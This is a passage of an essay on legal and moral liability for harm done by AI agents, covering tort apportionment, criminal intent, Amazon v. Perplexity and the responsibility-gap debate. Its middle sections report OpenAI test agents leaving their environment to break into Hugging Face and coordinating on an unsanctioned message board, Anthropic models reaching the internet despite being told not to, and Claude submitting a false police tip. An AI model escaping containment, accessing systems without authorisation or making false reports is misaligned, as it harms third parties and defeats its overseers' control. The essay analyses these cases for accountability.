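Suppose an AI agent does $100,000 of damage to a stranger's property. A court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the user for giving a reckless instruction, 50 per cent to the deployer for giving the agent far too much access, and 30 per cent to the developer for ignoring a known flaw. The deployer is insolvent and uninsured.

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $20,000 from the user and $30,000 from the developer, and loses the other $50,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can demand the full $100,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek *contribution* from the others. Many courts divide an insolvent party's share among the rest in proportion to their fault, so the user would owe another $20,000 and the developer another $30,000.

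| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| User bears | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Deployer bears | $0 | $0 |
| Developer bears | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Victim bears | $50,000 | $0 |

If the law does not divide the missing share among the other parties, the result depends on whom the victim chose to sue. A developer that had paid all the damages could recover only $20,000 from the user and would bear the other $80,000.

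Some American states combine the two rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the injury caused $60,000 of economic loss and $40,000 of pain and suffering, the victim would recover the whole $60,000 and half of the rest, $80,000 in total. Other states impose joint liability only on a defendant who was more than half to blame. No defendant in this example was, so the victim would again be $50,000 short.

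Joint liability protects the victim and gives developers a reason to check whether their customers can pay. But it is harsh on the user, who may be a private individual and bears 40 per cent of the loss despite being 20 per cent at fault. Lior would nevertheless make all the principals of an AI agent jointly and severally liable. She cites provisions from France and Louisiana, but these cover what several principals owe their shared agent, not what they owe a third party whom the agent injures. Her rule needs a separate justification, and the best one is probably the likelihood that one principal will be insolvent.

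### What contracts can shift

The three parties can agree in advance on who will ultimately bear a loss. A deployer may promise to *indemnify* the developer (reimburse it for claims), or a developer may cap what it owes the deployer. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates such indemnities with its customers, and argues that these agreements can redistribute the cost after a court has held the vendor liable.

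An indemnity is worth only as much as the party that gives it can pay. If the deployer in the example had promised to cover all the developer's losses, the developer would still bear its $60,000, because the deployer has no money. A developer that wants real protection has to require the deployer to carry insurance.

These agreements do not bind the victim, so a rejected applicant can sue Workday regardless of its contracts with employers. A company has more freedom to limit what it owes its own customers, though the law restricts this too. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and the EU's new product liability rules do not let manufacturers contract out of their liability to injured people. A developer may state in its terms that the user is solely responsible for whatever the agent does. At most, this lets the developer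 claim against the user after paying the victim, and few private users could reimburse it for a serious accident.

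## Criminal liability for acts done through people and machines

A developer and a deployer can agree in advance which of them will pay damages, but they cannot transfer a criminal conviction by contract. Criminal courts also start from the rule that each person answers for their own acts. In *R v Huggins* (1730), the judges stated this rule while accepting that a superior may have to pay for his deputy's acts in a civil case. John Huggins, the warden of the Fleet prison in London, had left its running to a deputy. A gaoler under the deputy locked a prisoner in a damp, newly built room, where the prisoner died. The judges refused to convict Huggins of murder because the jury had not found that he ordered the treatment or knew how dangerous it was.

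Damages shift a loss from one person to another, and it may be reasonable for even a careful employer to bear it. A criminal conviction, however, condemns someone and may put him in prison, which is hard to justify if he neither did the act nor meant it to happen. Most serious crimes therefore require a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. The Model Penal Code of 1962, a template that many American states have borrowed from, ranks four states of mind. A person acts *purposely* if she is trying to bring the result about, *knowingly* if she is practically certain it will follow, *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if she should have noticed such a risk but did not.

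Legislatures have made exceptions, mostly for food, pollution and similar matters of public safety. John Park ran Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors warned him about one dirty warehouse and later found rodents in another. He said he had delegated the cleaning to dependable staff. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried fines totalling $250, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so.

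### Crimes committed through other people

Under the rule of *innocent agency*, the law treats an act done by someone who is not culpable as the act of whoever arranged it. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead and gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, telling her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. In *R v Michael* (1840), English judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the boy knew nothing of her plan and was not the person she had meant to use. Under a similar US federal statute, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had done it.

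When the delegate knows what he is doing, both people can be guilty. If a landowner pays her gardener to burn down a neighbour's barn, he commits arson and she is an accomplice. An accomplice must intend to help or encourage the crime. For about thirty years, English courts convicted people who had joined in one crime of a worse crime committed by a companion, if they had foreseen that he might commit it. The UK Supreme Court ended that practice in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention.

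Asking someone to commit a crime is usually an offence in itself (*solicitation*), even if the person refuses. *Conspiracy* is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. In American federal courts, conspiracy can come close to vicarious liability. Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who dealt in untaxed whiskey. In 1946, the Supreme Court upheld Daniel's conviction for tax offences that Walter had committed to further their agreement, although Daniel took no direct part in them and was in prison during some of them. The Model Penal Code rejects this form of liability.

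Solicitation and conspiracy require a second person, so a landowner who tells her robot to burn a barn commits neither. She would probably still be liable if the police arrived before the fire started, because giving the order may already be an attempt. The Model Penal Code lists soliciting an innocent agent among the steps that can amount to an attempt.

A company has no mind, so courts attribute an employee's guilty mind to it. American federal courts do so if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, broke competition law by threatening to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a fund for attracting conventions to the city. His managers had twice told him not to. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway, much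 as the London bus company had to pay for the driver who raced against orders.

To decide whether a company is guilty of a crime, English courts have traditionally looked for guilt in someone senior enough to represent it. Tesco escaped conviction for a misleading price in 1971 because the person at fault was only a branch manager. Parliament has since allowed courts to attribute senior managers' economic crimes to the company. It has also made it an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud by its staff, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. Corporate manslaughter depends on how badly senior managers organised the work, so prosecutors need not prove that any one of them had a guilty mind. That offence could cover a firm whose robot killed someone. For most other serious crimes, a prosecutor still needs a guilty person whose state of mind a court can attribute to the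 firm, so a robot's act alone is not enough to convict the firm.

### A robot that takes the neighbour's logs

Suppose the neighbour keeps a stack of oak logs near the boundary. Theft in English law means dishonestly taking someone's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently.

In one version, the landowner tells her robot to bring the neighbour's logs to her shed. She is guilty of theft, just as if she had dragged them over with a rope. The law firm advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (Alston & Bird, 2026) likewise concludes that a user who orders an AI agent to break into a computer is guilty. The user has the guilty mind, and the agent is an instrument.

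In another case, she tells the robot to fetch two tonnes of logs by Friday. She knows that it has twice taken wood from other people's land and thinks it will probably do so again, though she would be just as happy with her own timber. She is reckless, which is not enough for theft. If the robot breaks the neighbour's fence on the way, she may be guilty of criminal damage, which can be committed recklessly. Her position would be worse if the neighbour's stack were the only wood within reach, because an English jury may find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew that it was.

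She might also try not to find out, for example by switching off the robot's camera. Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, as set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird expects this doctrine to matter most when a company gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids asking how it reached it. The firm also suggests that courts may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough. But foreseeability is normally a test of negligence, and it isn't enough to prove a crime that requires knowledge.

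In the last version, she gives the same order to a new robot, has plenty of timber of her own, and relies on a manual that says the machine never crosses a marked boundary. She has no guilty mind, so she commits neither theft nor criminal damage. However, English theft also covers someone who comes by property innocently and later decides to keep it, so she could become liable if she recognises the neighbour's logs in her shed and decides to keep them.

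A gardener who took the logs on his own initiative would be guilty of theft, whatever the landowner knew, but if a robot took them, perhaps nobody would be guilty.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the user's permission

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. In practice, almost any computer on the internet is a "protected computer". Victims can also sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. Courts interpret the statute's words the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a lawsuit between two companies can determine what counts as a crime.

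Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that its AI products were not allowed in the store. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon's refusal probably overrode the customers' consent. There was some support for this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company was liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called her ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents.

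The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) decided the appeal by interpreting the word "accesses". The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and he held that the Assistant is a tool used by the customer. The agent sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers directly.

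Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading of the statute could have made its own customers guilty of aiding a crime by asking a browser to buy something. He limited the ruling to the evidence so far. A company that controlled its agent differently might count as accessing the site, and the court did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid other kinds of liability for what the agent did.

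The court therefore never decided whether a customer's permission overrides a site's ban. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends in a forbidden agent may be breaking a contract even if nobody has committed a crime. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

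Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. The case against Perplexity is back in the trial court, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

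### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. The agents took data, and Hugging Face called the FBI.

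Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

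Most elements of the CFAA offence look easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers were protected computers, the agents obtained information from them, and Hugging Face had authorised none of it. The cost of responding to an attack on that scale would presumably exceed the $5,000 needed for a civil claim. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than Perplexity on the question of who accessed the computers. If an agent is the tool of whoever gives it a task, OpenAI was the user, because it gave the agents their task itself and not through a customer.

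The obstacle to prosecution is the statute's requirement that the defendant act "intentionally". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Tuquero reports that OpenAI took even longer than Hugging Face to discover what was happening. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

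Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expressed the opposite intuition to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession. But this replacement adds the missing element, because an employee who did these things would have a guilty mind, which a court could attribute to OpenAI. Ohm accepted at the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

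His substitution works less well for three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's models were running cybersecurity tests, and a configuration error let them reach the internet although they had been told they could not. A human tester who believed that every target was part of an exercise would have made an honest mistake, and might not be guilty either.

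#### Recklessness and the Morris worm

Another provision of the CFAA applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, that a company may be reckless if it disables the safeguards of a highly capable model and runs it with some connection to outside networks. That is a plausible description of recklessness, but this lower standard covers only the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

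The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged customers' cars. Porsche had sent the update on purpose, although it had not meant to cause damage.

The creator of the Morris worm was convicted even though the program ran out of his control. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged the rate, and machines at universities, military sites and research centres crashed. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. His sentence was probation, community service and a fine.

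Under *Morris*, a person who sends a program into other people's computers cannot escape liability by saying that the program then acted on its own. Morris had designed his program to get into machines he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to hack only inside a test. A prosecutor might try to apply *transferred intent*, the rule that someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. But that rule requires a criminal intent, and it is lawful to test software on systems you are entitled to attack.

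#### After the first incident

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know. After the second or third, he thinks, another would probably be at least knowing. This is persuasive on recklessness but less so on knowledge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, and agents break into a stranger's computer in one test out of every 2,000. The developer can expect about five intrusions a year and is more than 99 per cent certain of at least one. A firm that builds enough tunnels can be just as certain that a worker will die, but criminal courts do not ordinarily treat each death as a knowing killing, because they ask what someone knew about the particular event. A developer whose staff saw an intrusion begin and let the test continue would have a much weaker defence.

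Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved a test with reduced safeguards, which they say can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. Such a record can also help a prosecutor, because it proves that somebody was aware of the risk. Its value depends on whether the precautions it describes were reasonable.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes another way to find fault behind an autonomous system. A court would examine what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as indirect evidence about the people who built and used it. This could help show that someone designed an agent to steal while giving it innocent-sounding instructions. It would help less in the Hugging Face incident, where an agent's persistence in trying to pass a test is poor evidence that any employee wanted a break-in,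 especially when prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Gabriel Weil is therefore right, for this offence, to warn that nobody may be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. His warning is less certain for civil claims, since Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and fourteen other attorneys general joined him in asking the company to preserve its records, but nobody appears to have charged it.

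### A false tip to the police

Some offences consist of knowingly making a false statement. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

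Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A person who told an agent to invent a witness and fill in the form would be guilty, because he would know that the information was false and would have caused the agent to submit it. Someone who let an agent use real websites, aware that it might type nonsense into any forms it found, would be reckless at most, which is not enough for this offence. No report suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

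Even Kajunju's argument would not help a prosecutor much here, because a company may know that its models sometimes make things up without knowing that one is lying to a detective. A slow response does not complete the offence either, because the offence concerns giving the information. The delay did draw a political reaction. Stanciuc reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that it would not tolerate late notification.

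### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy on models' hacking skills, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the CFAA to cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Hawley's office announced it on 1 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. It does not appear to have passed either chamber. (It is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July.)

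The bill would create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if he knew that his agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer that failed to take reasonable precautions would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either group. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

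The rule for operators seems to attribute the recklessness to the agent, which has no state of mind for a court to assess. Just before the announcement, Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make users liable for deploying an agent recklessly, a standard that would be easier to apply. Under either wording, an operator who had no reason to expect an intrusion would not be criminally liable.

The developer's rule is much stricter. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and serious hacking crimes rarely rest on negligence. The standard would also rule out few defendants, since every leading developer now knows that its models can hack. The result would depend almost entirely on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. For the Hugging Face breach, a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable for OpenAI to reduce its models' safeguards to measure a danger, and whether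 its other precautions were good enough. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would face a further difficulty, because users can remove the safeguards.

Most of the opposition at the September hearing was about keeping up with China, which was the main concern of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee and is also President Trump's reason for holding back on regulation. Bailey made a more legal objection. He told Johnson that computer crime laws are meant to be neutral between technologies, and doubted that amending the CFAA for AI would help. A neutral statute that punishes intentional intrusion leaves out most accidents, whatever technology causes them. Supporters of the bill have to argue that accidents by AI agents deserve criminal punishment, even though badly tested ordinary software would normally lead only to a lawsuit.

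### When the machine is driving

Prosecutors have had to decide whom to charge after an automated car killed someone. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept changing how it classified her and did not brake in time. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee at the wheel, was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking down while a television talent show streamed on a phone.

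In 2019, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, and a driver who looks away from the road for long stretches is reckless whether or not the car steers itself. Federal accident investigators had also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its poor supervision of test drivers. But a prosecutor could connect Vasquez's conduct to a recognised offence more easily than they could connect a series of management decisions to one. Many writers think this pattern is unfair to the human nearest the machine.

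Britain has different rules for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, such as careless or dangerous driving if it runs a red light or hits a cyclist. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car signals the person to take over and the notice period runs out. Vasquez would not have qualified for the immunity, because a test car that needs constant watching is not an authorised self-driving vehicle.

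The act also requires a company to take responsibility for how the car drives before anyone may use it in this way. If the car then breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation, without having to prove a guilty mind. The company is not guilty of careless driving, but it commits a crime if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information, or withholds information they need. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

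Criminal liability thus depends mainly on whether people told the regulator the truth, which a court can test in the ordinary way without having to decide what the software intended at the junction. But if the company told the truth and a self-driving car still made a fatal mistake, the victim's family may see nobody convicted.

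## Moral responsibility for delegated acts and the responsibility gap argument

A family can still ask who deserves blame if nobody is convicted. Blaming someone means thinking it fair to resent what she did and to expect remorse from her.

### Two people, one killing

Suppose a man pays a stranger to shoot his business partner. The stranger has a week to think about it and could refuse at any point, but he fires the shot. Both the stranger and the client are fully responsible for the death. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that several people can each bear full responsibility for the same outcome.

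Compensation is divided among the people responsible, as fault was for the Key Largo crash, because victims can recover a loss only once. Moral blame is not divided this way, since someone who orders a murder could then reduce his own blame by hiring ten killers instead of one.

Some principals are blameless for what a free delegate does. If a mother lends her grown-up son her car and he uses it to rob a bank, she is not to blame, because she neither wanted nor expected the robbery. If she had known of his plan, his free choice to carry it out would not excuse her.

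### Control and knowledge

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance excuse a person, and most philosophers still set two corresponding conditions for responsibility. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known what she was doing or been at fault for not knowing. If the wind blows a man off a ledge and he lands on a pedestrian, he fails the control condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle fails the knowledge condition.

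Philosophers disagree about how much control moral responsibility requires. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that the act must come from the person's own way of deciding, which must respond to reasons. A kleptomaniac who would steal even with a police officer watching lacks this control, while an ordinary shoplifter has it.

Neither condition has to hold at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but he could have stopped drinking three hours earlier, and he knew he had the car with him. Philosophers call this appeal to an earlier choice *tracing*. It matters for delegation because a principal is usually elsewhere when the harm occurs. The landowner who goes out for the day cannot stop the beech from falling on the house, but she chose who or what would cut it and gave the instructions. Whether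 she deserves blame depends on what she knew, or should have found out, when she made those choices.

### Complicity

The control condition seems to excuse people whose contribution made no difference. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown. He argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make to it. They need only a *participatory intention*, the intention to do their part in something a group does together. On this view, a client who hires a killer through a chain of replaceable go-betweens is as much to blame as one who hires the killer directly, and the go-betweens are no less to blame for being replaceable.

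Kutz's account works less well for someone who knowingly helps a wrongdoer without sharing his aim. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some of its organisers controlled refugee camps across the border in Zaire and diverted part of the aid. The aid agencies knew this and hated it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who discuss the camps in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that a knowing contribution can be enough for complicity. Blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the helper contributed, and how much the contribution mattered. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame. They also think complicity can be the right choice overall, so an agency that stayed to feed refugees may have acted well and still be answerable for its contribution to the wrong.

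A company that runs AI agents knowing that they sometimes break into strangers' computers looks more like the aid agencies than the client, since it does not want the break-ins. But an accomplice must have a wrongdoer to assist, so if the machine cannot do wrong, the company cannot be its accomplice. In that case, either the company is responsible in its own right or nobody is.

### Regret without fault

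People can also regret their part in harm for which nobody is to blame. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls *agent-regret*, which no bystander feels, however sorry the bystander is. Others will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he accepted the consolation too quickly. Agent-regret may lead him to visit the parents or offer help, although it would be wrong to punish him.

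Williams limits agent-regret to a person's own acts, or at most to acts in which she sees herself as a participant. Principals can see themselves as participants in the acts they delegate. If a gardener fells a landowner's beech with proper care and hidden rot brings it down on the neighbour's roof, the landowner has done nothing wrong. It would still be odd if she felt no more than someone who read about it in the newspaper, since she owned the tree and gave the order.

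### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. A gap exists when a machine causes harm for which someone should be responsible but no one is. The general argument that such gaps exist has five steps.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully control or predict a machine that learns and changes its own behaviour in use.
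3. So neither its makers nor its operators are responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* focuses on the second step. A programmer who writes every rule can in principle find the line that caused an accident, but one who trains a neural network never writes such a line. A machine that learns by trial and error among the public will also make some of its errors there. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

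Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, not through a targeting error. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

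Sparrow then adds the moral premise that soldiers may not fight in a way that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people they kill. He argues that soldiers owe their enemies at least this much respect, that denying it treats those enemies like vermin, and that a dead enemy's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He concludes that if no one can answer for the bombing, using such weapons is unethical.

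### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow holds the programmers responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway has accepted the risk. More fundamentally, when a weapon can learn, its choices reflect its experience as much as its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

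Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the same rule suits a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the aircraft truly chooses its targets, as a shell does not, the officer's order influences the bombing without determining it, and she would be blamed for a decision she did not control.

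The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that someone is responsible only if it makes sense to punish them, and that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could lock the robot up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to pity it, and if they would owe it compensation on learning that another aircraft had dropped the bomb and the robot had been wrongly punished. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting problem the lack of an "appropriate subject of punishment".

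Sparrow uses the child soldier to show that something can be independent enough to excuse its commander without being responsible for its own acts. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions that his commander does not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects military robots to remain in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future. An army can still hold the commanding officer responsible for what they do, but that is unfair to her, and failing to do so wrongs the people they kill.

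### Whether autonomy excuses the principal

Sparrow states that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The hired killer is a counterexample, because he acts autonomously and his client is still responsible for the death. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the death, whereas the officer wanted the prisoners alive, which makes her more like the mother who lent the car. That distinction is fair, but by drawing it Sparrow would give up the general claim about autonomy. The officer's excuse would then depend on what she intended and could expect, as it would if she had sent a human pilot.

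Even if nobody can predict which target a learning weapon will choose, its makers and users can know before they deploy it that it is unpredictable. An officer who deploys it anyway makes a choice that she controls, and tracing applies to her much as it does to the drunk driver. This is probably the most damaging objection to the first step of the argument, because it shows that responsibility for an outcome does not require anyone to predict the particular act. The objection has a limit, though, because she may have been right to take a small risk for an important mission, and then she is not to blame for what followed.

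In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich questions the argument's third step, which assumes that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. No officer fully controls human troops either. A lieutenant cannot determine what a frightened private will do at a checkpoint, but she decides whether there is a checkpoint, who stands at it and when they may shoot. Himmelreich argues that being in command can give an officer enough control to be responsible, and he sees no reason why this should not also apply to robots. Sparrow can answer that if the private shoots a family without cause, people can blame the private as well. If a robot does it, only the lieutenant is left to blame, and her fault may be much smaller than the private's would be.

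Sven Nyholm doubts that machines act independently in the sense the argument needs. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he grants that a self-driving car or a military robot is a limited kind of agent that pursues goals within some domain and follows rules. But people set the goals, supervise the machine and can stop or modify it. He therefore treats people and machines as collaborators, with the people in charge, and looks for responsibility among those who supervise. His account fits a car whose maker can change the whole fleet's software overnight better than it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face before anyone at OpenAI noticed. A defender of Nyholm would say that failing to supervise those agents was itself something people did, which leads back to the choice to deploy them.

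*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow in the journal that published his paper, rejects his middle region. It argues that a weapon cannot coherently be said to make real decisions but bear no responsibility for them. On this view, either the weapon is a genuine agent, and people should treat it as one, or the decision belongs to the people and institutions that built it.

Child soldiers are a problem for that view, since they do seem to make decisions without being fully responsible for them. They are also a problem for Sparrow, because hardly anyone concludes that the adults who use them are blameless. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat, but the charges did not cover the killings those children carried out. One would expect roughly the same for an officer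 who sends out a weapon she should not have trusted. She would answer for sending it out, but not for each death it caused.

### Whether a gap would matter

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs asks believers in the responsibility gap to say more exactly when one occurs, because many apparent cases involve somebody's negligence or an ordinary accident. He also asks why a gap would be bad, and argues that neither its likely consequences nor the rules of just war give much reason to worry.

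To see the force of the second challenge, suppose human pilots deliberately attack surrendering soldiers on two missions in every 10,000, and the AI aircraft does so on one. An air force that switches to the AI halves the number of these atrocities, but if its officers were careful, nobody is to blame for those that remain. A soldier who is about to surrender would surely prefer to face the machine. Sparrow has to say that the air force should keep its human pilots anyway, or at least that having nobody to blame counts heavily against the lives saved. He does accept that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and one mission in 10,000 does not sound typical.

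Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technology. Someone who cannot fairly punish a developer can still demand an explanation and insist on repairs, and people may be able to adapt some of their responses to the machine itself. This is a useful corrective to Sparrow, who closely links responsibility to punishment, but it is a less satisfying answer for a widow who thinks her husband's death deserves more than a corrected model.

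In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener accepts for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asks whether people can close them by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons under her command do. Kiener rejects this proposal because a friend can pay a man's fine but cannot come to deserve his prison sentence. He argues that a person can instead make herself *answerable*, which gives victims a right to an explanation from her and obliges her to treat the harm as hers to address. She can do this before or after the harm by saying so, much as people give consent.

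Kiener's proposal would give the lorry driver's visit to the parents a definite moral effect. Its weakness is that someone must volunteer to take responsibility. Organisations can stay silent if they would rather not explain themselves, or offer a practised apology that commits them to nothing.

### What defenders say is still missing

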